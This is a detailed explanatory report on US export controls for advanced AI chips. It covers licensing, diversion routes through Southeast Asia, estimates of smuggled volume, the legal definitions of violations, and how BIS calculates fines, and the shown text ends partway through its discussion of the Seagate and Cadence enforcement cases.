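# Penalties for Diverting AI Chips: Fines, Loss of Export Privileges and Cut-off by Suppliers

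## How AI chip exports are licensed and policed

AI chips are processors built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. US firms, above all Nvidia, design most of those sold abroad. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China and some other countries, and firms need a licence to send them there. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, place or use that the rules or its licence do not allow. Some firms divert chips by shipping them without a licence, and others by obtaining them lawfully and then passing them to a buyer the licence does not cover. Penalties include fines, prison and a ban on dealing in US-controlled goods. Some engineers have also proposed chips that stop working in places where they are not allowed.

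### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, without which designing a modern chip would be impractical. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then produces them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, and it needs manufacturing equipment, much of which is American.

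The finished chips go to a server maker, which mounts several of them in one machine with memory, networking and cooling. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, name Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE among these firms. They depend on Nvidia for the chips and for firmware, the low-level software a chip needs to run. Some data centres buy straight from Nvidia or from a server maker. Others buy from small resellers, which are numerous and scattered and get their stock from a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow Electronics). After the sale, the data centre still needs the manufacturer for firmware updates and repairs. Anyone who supplies what a chip designer, server maker or data centre needs is an upstream vendor, and a vendor's refusal to supply would be an effective punishment because these needs continue.

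The first buyer of an AI chip is often not its end user. In its *Segment Information* for the 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA estimates that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026) in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that every handover on the way to the end user is a chance for someone to divert the chips. US officers also have fewer chances to intervene because factories outside the United States make most of these chips.

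### Which chips need a licence

The controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military applications. Unlike the statutes before it, ECRA has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The last of those statutes lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the system going until Congress passed ECRA. Under the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and decides on licence applications. The Defense Department has a large say in reviewing those applications.

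Whether a shipment needs a licence generally depends on the item, its destination country, who will use it and what for, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide from February 2026. Advanced AI chips are classified under the number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites both numbers in describing a bill to require security features on such chips.

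A chip's performance determines whether it falls into those classes. The October 2022 rule set thresholds for computing power and data-transfer speed, and it controlled only chips that exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. A year later the government dropped the data-speed test, and Nvidia brought out the H20, as The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* recounts. The 2023 rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled, and a lower-scoring chip can be too if it packs a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores nearly 16,000, while the H20 scores about 2,400.

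Licensing can depend as much on the user as on the chip. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled items without a licence, and it often refuses to grant one. Until January 2026, BIS also presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced chips anywhere in China. It then began reviewing applications for some earlier-generation models case by case, with conditions attached to each licence.

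US agencies summarise the reach of the EAR as "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar and Grunewald). The regulations cover re-exports, from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, from one user to another within a foreign country, as well as the first shipment out of the United States, because they would otherwise be easy to evade. A Malaysian company that sells an Nvidia server to a Chinese buyer may need permission from BIS even though neither party is American. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to chips made abroad if the manufacturer used certain US technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment derives from them, and if the product is going to a destination or buyer that the rule names. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore fall under US law without entering the United States.

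Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a reseller does only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that sees warning signs in a deal must ask questions and may not protect itself by avoiding the answers.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS can use its administrative authority to fine a company, American or foreign, or restrict its trade without a criminal trial. The Justice Department prosecutes, which for a suspect abroad means an indictment and then, if the other country cooperates, extradition. The two often work on the same case at once. The main difference is that a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, whereas BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing that the company knew of the violation. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, note that BIS has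 reportedly been reluctant to use that power, and argue that this leaves companies with little reason to check their customers more closely than the law requires.

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file details of the shipment electronically, where BIS and Customs and Border Protection can read them. Customs officers can hold suspect cargo at the port. Leads also come from intelligence, industry tips, companies that report themselves, and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be.

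A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia doesn't pass through a US port, though, so for much of this trade BIS depends on its very small overseas staff. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported that BIS had two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also limit what BIS can investigate inside China. BIS's budget was $191 million in 2025. Congress has since approved a 23 percent increase for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough for the job.

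### The usual diversion route

Most known schemes follow a similar pattern. A buyer in China deals with a broker, who uses a company outside China, often a new one with no history in computing. That company orders servers and names an end user in a country such as Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The goods go to a freight forwarder or a rented warehouse, where someone may change the labels, then to Hong Kong or mainland China. In the three US prosecutions that Morrison Foerster summarises, shippers described the chips as "adapters", named freight forwarders as the final customers, and took payment from Chinese companies not named on the shipping papers. Chinese sellers have told journalists that they label shipments as tea or toys.

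Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found traces of this route in commercial trade records, which showed 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the receiving end, Chinese government records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials for the work. These numbers are small, but Kondi could count only chips named in documents, and competent smugglers avoid naming them.

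Chinese companies can also use restricted chips by renting them in data centres abroad and working over the internet. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Only the smuggled chips count as diversion, but a company that openly rents out chips can also be suspected of smuggling.

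### How many chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the fullest estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so newer chips count for more than one; in actual chips the median is about 466,000. That would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. One could argue that about the global supply, but it is hard to reconcile with the estimated share of China's computing power.

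Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, the researchers added up every diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced that figure to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. This gave 700,000. The final figure is a weighted combination of the two estimates.

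Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling depends heavily on the share that is detected. It assumed about 25 percent, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two cases also make up nearly nine-tenths of the list of allegations. One is the $2.5 billion of servers in the indictment of people connected with Super Micro. The other is some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in late 2025 when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of those chips, though Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of the missing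 chips reached China, but without them the list shrinks to about 170,000.

Other estimates broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Grunewald and Fist put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its own vendor calculation on theirs. All three rely on largely the same newspaper investigations.

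Customs statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some mismatch is normal, partly because importers tend to record where goods originated and exporters where they are going next, so a lawful sale through a third port can also create a gap, but this one is very wide. At the server prices in Epoch AI's list, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, through Malaysia alone. A total in the low hundreds of thousands therefore seems well supported, but whether it is nearer 300,000 or a million depends on a detection rate that is close to a guess.

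### The possible sanctions

BIS's strongest administrative measure is the denial order, which bars a person from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR. BIS can also issue a suspended denial order, which takes effect if an offender breaks the terms of a settlement. Suppliers can also stop selling. The newest proposals would act on the chip itself. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a chip computes only while it holds a short-lived "execution lease", which it renews by passing a location check. If it fails the check, it halts when the lease runs out and resumes once it passes again.

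| Sanction | Who imposes it | On whom it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | BIS | Exporters, resellers and brokers, US or foreign |
| Prison, criminal fine, forfeiture | Courts, after prosecution by the Justice Department or by a transit country under its own law | People and companies that break the rules wilfully |
| Detention or seizure of cargo | Customs and BIS | The owner of the shipment |
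| Refusal or revocation of licences | BIS | The applicant or licence holder |
| Denial order, immediate or suspended | BIS | The person it names, and indirectly that person's trading partners |
| Entity List | BIS | Foreign parties, through their suppliers |
| Cut-off from chips, EDA software or manufacturing | Upstream vendors, by their own decision or because BIS requires a licence | The customer |
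| Withholding of firmware, support or permission to run (largely proposed) | The chip's manufacturer, or a verifier acting for a regulator | Whoever holds the chip, including a later buyer who knew nothing |

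## Which acts break the rules: resale, unreported use and stockpiling

A buyer of AI chips can undermine the controls by reselling the chips, using them in ways the government doesn't know about, or stockpiling more than it needs before a ban. These acts are punishable only if they fit a violation defined in the EAR. BIS's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement, lists ten kinds, including trading without a required licence, breaching a licence's terms, making false statements, failing to report, and handling goods while knowing that someone has broken the rules with them. Attempting a violation, conspiring in one or helping someone else to commit one also counts. Resale often fits one of these descriptions, unreported use does so less often than one might expect, and stockpiling on its own does not.

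### Resale and the terms of a licence

Resale here means passing a chip to a new holder, whether by sale, loan or gift. Outside the United States, it counts as a re-export or an in-country transfer. The term "in-country transfer" also covers a change in the chip's use, so a company can make one without moving the chip. Re-exports and in-country transfers are lawful unless the regulations require a licence for that chip, destination, user or purpose. For example, a German company that sells used H100s to a French one generally needs no licence.

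A licence adds its own limits. General Prohibition Nine, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), forbids violating the "terms or conditions" of a licence, and no licence exception (a standing permission to export without applying for a licence) overrides it. If a licence allows a data centre to hold chips only for its own use, selling them to any other company is a violation.

The licences now on offer for China show how detailed such terms can be. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the speed-times-bit-length score from the 2023 rule) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. An applicant has to certify, with evidence, that:

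- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that American customers need;
- the total computing power of that model shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States;
- no military, military-intelligence or weapons user, and no party on the Entity List, will get the chips or remote access to them;
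- the buyer checks its own customers and keeps the site physically secure;
- a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass AI models trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The applicant must also give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

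The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for re-exports and in-country transfers of the same chips there. A Shanghai company that lawfully receives H200s therefore can't lawfully sell them to another local company without a new licence, which it probably won't get. BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites in other countries, so it is easier to get a licence to send an H200 to Shanghai than to a Shanghai company's data centre in Malaysia.

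### What a seller has to know

Most diverted chips pass through several hands, and usually only one of those parties ships them to China. General Prohibition Ten lets BIS pursue the others. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use, lend, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation involving the item has happened or is about to happen. BIS states elsewhere in the regulations that this binds people outside the United States who had no part in the original deal. A warehouse owner in Hong Kong who knows that the crates hold smuggled servers breaks US law by storing them, as does a bank that knowingly finances the sale. Repair and support count as servicing, so the rule also applies to manufacturers that knowingly provide them for diverted chips.

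Much then depends on how the regulations define "knowledge". The definition covers certainty about a circumstance and also, in wording BIS has quoted in a rulemaking notice, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. An article on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog summarises the standard as "What did you really think was happening?" and traces it to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, which has contained it since 1988. The EAR adopted it in 1996.

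BIS calls the warning signs in a deal "red flags". One red flag does not prove knowledge, but BIS can infer it when an exporter sees several and ships anyway, and BIS has reached settlements on that basis. The standard is still hard to apply in borderline cases, because "high probability" is not defined as a number and someone who honestly failed to notice the signs has not disregarded or avoided them.

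BIS can fine an exporter that ships a chip without a required licence even if it cannot prove that the exporter acted knowingly. Knowledge matters most when the first sale needs no licence but the buyer then breaks the rules.

Suppose a distributor sells 50 servers to a company in Malaysia that is two months old, has no website, gives a freight forwarder's address and pays from a Hong Kong bank account. The company is a shell, and the servers end up in Shenzhen. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* describes a similar case in Florida, in which four people used a sham company to send 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. For most of the past few years, a sale to a genuine Malaysian company needed no licence, so BIS would have had to show that the distributor knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the servers were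 going to China. It could probably have shown this from the warning signs in the distributor's sale, but it might not have been able to if the shell had had an office, a website and a local bank account.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS began on 19 November 2026 to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, but the exporter has to report those sales. A distributor that ships to the Malaysian shell without a licence now commits a violation even if the shell fooled it completely. If it applies for a licence, it has to give the government the buyer's account of the deal before the goods leave.

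### Chinese buyers outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips openly, through a subsidiary in another country. BIS has tried to stop this since 17 November 2023 by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS folded the 2023 requirement into it. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS said it would not enforce the new rule, and a year later exporters were still asking whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had been in force throughout because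 it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

A Reuters report, carried by the South China Morning Post as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, instead described the guidance as a move to close a potential loophole that the Commerce Department itself had created. Tom's Hardware relayed one unnamed source's guess that the shipments ran to hundreds of thousands. If that figure refers to chips, as the site's headline says, it could rival Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025, but one anonymous guess is weak evidence. If BIS is right, every unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary during that year was a violation. But an exporter that read the May 2025 announcement differently would have a decent argument for leniency, because BIS took a year to correct the misunderstanding.

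BIS was more lenient with data centres that already had the chips. "Until further notice", bona fide operators whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR need not stop using, storing or servicing them because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. General Prohibition Ten would otherwise forbid an operator to keep running chips that it knew were exported unlawfully. The concession does not protect the seller, and BIS can withdraw it at any time.

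### Unreported use

A foreign owner of restricted chips generally does not have to tell the US government what it does with them. Under the EAR, failing to report is a violation only where a regulation, a licence or an order requires a report. BIS invites people who learn of somebody else's violation to report it, but the regulations state that they are not required to. A company that discovers its own violation does not have to disclose it either, but if the violation is significant and BIS finds out, BIS will count the silence against the company.

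False statements are easier to punish. Part 764 forbids anyone to mislead BIS, directly or through another person, in connection with an export. A buyer that signs an end-user statement naming itself, while planning to send the servers to someone else, breaks this rule even if it gives the statement only to the seller. The regulations also treat every such statement as continuing in effect, so the buyer must tell BIS in writing immediately if the facts or its intentions change in a way that matters. A statement that was true when a company signed it can therefore lead to a violation a year later. The January 2026 rule relies heavily on this duty, because it requires an exporter that learns of a new Chinese tenant on its customer's H200s to update the list of remote users on file.

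Remote use was the large gap in the rules. Renting chips to Chinese firms was generally lawful unless a licence condition forbade it, because ECRA and the EAR regulate the movement of items, and a Chinese engineer who logs in to a server in Johor does not move one. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. According to Asia Times, Chinese AI firms that rent Nvidia-powered servers in Southeast Asia would need a US export licence to continue. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but as of September it needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

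The administration then acted without Congress, through a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop the use of foreign data centres to get round the limits on physical shipments, and credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It does not regulate logging in to the data centre.

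The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share workloads and data as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two linked buildings.

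Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company has 5,000 H100s in Johor and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The rented chips come to about 32 million TPP, well over the limit. A year ago this was generally lawful. Now the company needs a licence. If it was already serving the customer when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". If it rented out only 700 chips, the rule would not apply. A Chinese developer could still try to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. That would be awkward for training one very large model but adequate for many other uses. The regulations also forbid any transaction intended to evade them, so an arrangement designed to stay under the limit could itself be a violation, though BIS would have to prove the intent.

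The legal basis of BIS's interim rule is less secure than its text suggests. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements on the legality of earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable", and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. A statute would settle more of these questions than an interim rule can. It would also cover chip rental directly, so BIS would not need to treat a change of customer as a transfer of the chip.

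The November rule doesn't seem to cover an American cloud company that rents chips in a US data centre to a Chinese firm, because the chips are never exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. In June, two members of Congress proposed a modest remedy, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not require them to.

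### Stockpiling

BIS's list of violations does not include owning a lot of chips, so whether a stockpile is legal depends on how the owner got it. Suppose two companies in Shenzhen each have 10,000 Nvidia chips in a warehouse, still in their boxes. The first bought H800s in September 2023, when that model was under the limits, because it expected the US government to tighten them. The second bought smuggled H100s in 2024. Assuming the first company was not on the Entity List, it has done nothing wrong and may install and use the chips. It would need a licence to sell any to another Chinese company now, because that would be an in-country transfer. If the second company knew its chips were smuggled, it broke the law by buying them and breaks it again by storing them.

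Buying more than a licence allows is also an offence, though again not because of the size of the stockpile. If BIS licenses 5,000 chips and the exporter ships 7,000, the exporter has sent 2,000 without permission, and a buyer that knowingly ordered them has helped it do so. A buyer that gets round the limit by ordering through companies it secretly controls also makes false statements and probably commits evasion. The January 2026 rule limits volume too, but it caps a chip model's total sales to China in proportion to its American sales, with no limit for any single buyer. One Chinese company could therefore lawfully buy a large share of the permitted total and store the chips, provided that what it told the exporter was true.

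The AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer to regulating accumulation. It divided countries into tiers, with close allies able to buy almost freely and arms-embargoed countries hardly at all. Each of the many countries in between received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, after which BIS would refuse further licences. A single buyer in one of those countries could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Operators of large data centres could apply for a special status that allowed them to build more if they met security standards and reported regularly to BIS. The offence would still have been importing beyond the allowance, so buyers could lawfully have hoarded chips within it. But the allocations would have given BIS a running count of who had what, and the rule would have barred buyers from dividing a large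 order among shell companies to stay under the annual limit. None of this was put into practice, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of what was left.

The Diffusion Rule also shows how a government can encourage stockpiling. It appeared in January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That gave buyers four months to stock up lawfully. BIS put the November 2026 rule into force three days after filing the text, with a conditional 30-day exception for goods already in transit. Chips that had been ordered but were still in the factory did not qualify. BIS can move this fast because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual requirement to consult first. Short notice is the only real defence against stockpiling before a ban, because purchases made while they were still legal cannot be punished afterwards.

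### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

These definitions are hardest to apply to US-registered companies with Chinese owners. CBS News identified two, RiCloud AI and Aivres, in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November. The fullest summary is ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

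RiCloud, a data-centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a company based in Shenzhen whose chief executive holds a degree from a Chinese military college. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later a "preferred" partner with priority access to advanced chips. This year it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small Taiwanese whisky importer that made a profit of $609,000 in 2025. Agencia has since taken on roughly half a billion dollars in data-centre commitments, after Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

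The server maker Aivres used the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, until the United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list. A New York Times analysis of trade records found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The servers went to Megaspeed and a Malaysian company, Aolani. Both provide cloud services to the Chinese groups Alibaba and ByteDance.

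Nvidia's sale to such a company in California is not an export, so it needs no licence. BIS's May guidance refers to destinations outside the United States, and the November rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. Neither Chinese ownership nor a chief executive's education by itself makes the purchase a violation. General Prohibition Ten would apply to Nvidia only if Nvidia knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the buyer would later break the rules. A ten-week-old company with a parent in Shenzhen would seem to warrant some questions from the seller. CBS News asked Nvidia what background checks it had made before approving RiCloud, and Nvidia did not respond.

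If the company then keeps the servers in California and its customers log in from abroad, it exports nothing. If it ships them to its own data centre in Malaysia and leases them out there, it is sending advanced chips abroad for a company with a Chinese parent. On BIS's reading, that has required a licence since November 2023. Since 19 November 2026 it also needs a licence because the destination is Malaysia, and it can't use the exemption for American buyers because its ultimate parent is not American. A further licence requirement applies if it knows that the data centre will supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

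Until a few weeks ago, selling the servers to a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company, as Aivres did, needed no licence if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to expect diversion. This was true even if the buyer's main customers were Chinese. Much of the trade that CBS News and the New York Times described may therefore have been lawful at the time, which would explain why the authorities have brought no case against the two companies over it.

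The ownership test depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it can miss a company with Chinese minority shareholders. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), published on 4 December, reported that one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. A minority stake does not make its holder the ultimate parent, so the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers would not automatically cover such a company. BIS could still refuse it a licence or restrict it by name.

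## Fines and how they are set

The legal maximum for a civil fine depends mainly on the value of the goods, so it rises quickly for AI servers. BIS often settles for much less, but in its largest case of 2026 the fine was the maximum.

### The legal maximum

ECRA limits the civil fine for each violation to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the fixed sum as $374,474. If V is the value of the transaction:

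**maximum fine per violation = the greater of $374,474 and 2 × V**

The Act sets the fixed sum at $300,000, and agencies normally raise such figures for inflation every January. The last increase took effect on 15 January 2025. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, OMB, the White House budget office, cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left it without October 2025 consumer-price data. The freeze covers export-control fines, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*, so the 2025 figure still applies.

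Once a transaction is worth more than $187,237, twice its value exceeds the fixed sum. RiCloud's lease of 300 servers for $120 million comes to $400,000 a server. At that price, smuggling even one server could bring a fine of $800,000.

The fixed sum matters more for cheap goods. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian manufacturer, sold brushes used in chipmaking to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations between 2021 and 2024, involving goods worth a total of $400,088. Twice that value is about $800,000, but 18 times the fixed sum is about $6.7 million. BIS settled for $1.7 million, over four times the brushes' value.

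The limit applies to each violation, so the total fine also depends on how BIS counts violations. One unlicensed shipment with false papers can be two violations, each with its own maximum. BIS's penalty guidelines provide some restraint by having officials consider whether related violations came from the same mistake and whether each did separate harm.

BIS works out the value of a transaction from invoices, shipping documents and customs declarations. Smuggled servers are often resold several times at rising prices, so the broker who makes the last sale can face a higher maximum fine than the distributor who made the first.

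BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a case. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 in April 2026 to extend this to ten years (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). The extra time would help in cases of diversion through chains of shell companies, which can take years to trace.

### From the maximum to a settlement

Most companies that BIS accuses settle. In those cases, BIS follows guidelines published as a supplement to Part 766 of the EAR. The guidelines, last overhauled in September 2024, leave BIS a lot of discretion.

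BIS investigators first decide whether the conduct deserves a fine. They can close the case, send a warning letter or bring in prosecutors. In 2022, BIS also introduced settlements without a fine for cases too serious for a warning letter but not egregious. To settle this way, a company has to admit its conduct and accept duties such as staff training, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*.

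If BIS wants to impose a fine, it usually sends the company a proposed charging letter listing the violations it intends to allege. The company can negotiate or contest the charges before an administrative law judge. An internal panel, the Administrative Case Review Board, advises the head of enforcement at important stages and is supposed to keep the treatment of companies consistent.

BIS then calculates a base penalty, which depends on whether the company reported itself and whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. To decide whether a case is egregious, officials look mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, whether its managers knew what was happening, and how much the violation harmed the purpose of the controls. Because of this last factor, a sale to a Chinese military laboratory would be treated as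 more serious than the same sale to a furniture company.

A voluntary self-disclosure earns credit only if it reaches BIS before the government has learned of substantially the same facts from another source and begun to investigate. The company can send a short notice first and generally has 180 days to follow it with a full account. A company that waits until an agent contacts it can no longer earn this credit, although it can still earn credit for cooperating.

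| Type of case | Base penalty if the company disclosed it | Base penalty if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the full transaction value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the full legal maximum |

The legal maximum fine for an expensive item is twice the transaction value, so a company that discloses an egregious violation faces the same upper limit as a company that hides an ordinary violation.

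Until September 2024, BIS capped the base penalty in non-egregious cases at $250,000 per violation, or $125,000 if the violator disclosed it. It then removed those caps, so a distributor that carelessly ships $10 million of servers in one unlicensed sale now faces a base penalty of up to $10 million, 40 times the old limit. This change attracted much less attention than the big settlements, but it probably matters more to an ordinary chip reseller.

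BIS then adjusts the figure. It lowers it for a good compliance programme, prompt repairs to a bad one, exceptional cooperation, or evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence if the company had applied. It raises it if the company chose not to disclose a significant violation. A company that reports someone else's violation can earn credit towards a future case of its own. The old guidelines set percentages for some of these reductions, such as 25 to 40 percent for exceptional cooperation. The 2024 version dropped them, which makes fines harder to predict.

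Finally, BIS settles how much the company actually pays, and when. It can accept instalments or suspend part or all of the fine, usually because the company can't afford it or will spend the money on compliance. BIS suspended Coastal's entire $1.7 million fine for a year because the company had limited ability to pay, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). In return, Coastal's compliance staff must take training, and the company must audit its own exports and show BIS the results within nine months. If prosecutors are also involved, the agencies can credit one penalty against another so that the company does not pay twice for the same conduct.

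### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020 to cover more foreign-made goods going to Huawei. Seagate's two competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued until September 2021 and shipped more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. It said it had believed the sales were lawful.

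Seagate's fine was 27 percent of the value of the goods and about 14 percent of the $2.2 billion the formula would have allowed. BIS said the fine was still more than double Seagate's estimated net profit on the sales, which implies a profit below $150 million. Seagate is paying $15 million a quarter over five years, and also accepted several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order.

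Cadence, one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, sold design tools and related hardware to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because of supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons research. Cadence's Chinese staff dealt with the university under another name, and the sales and later transfers ran until 2021. The goods were worth about $45 million.

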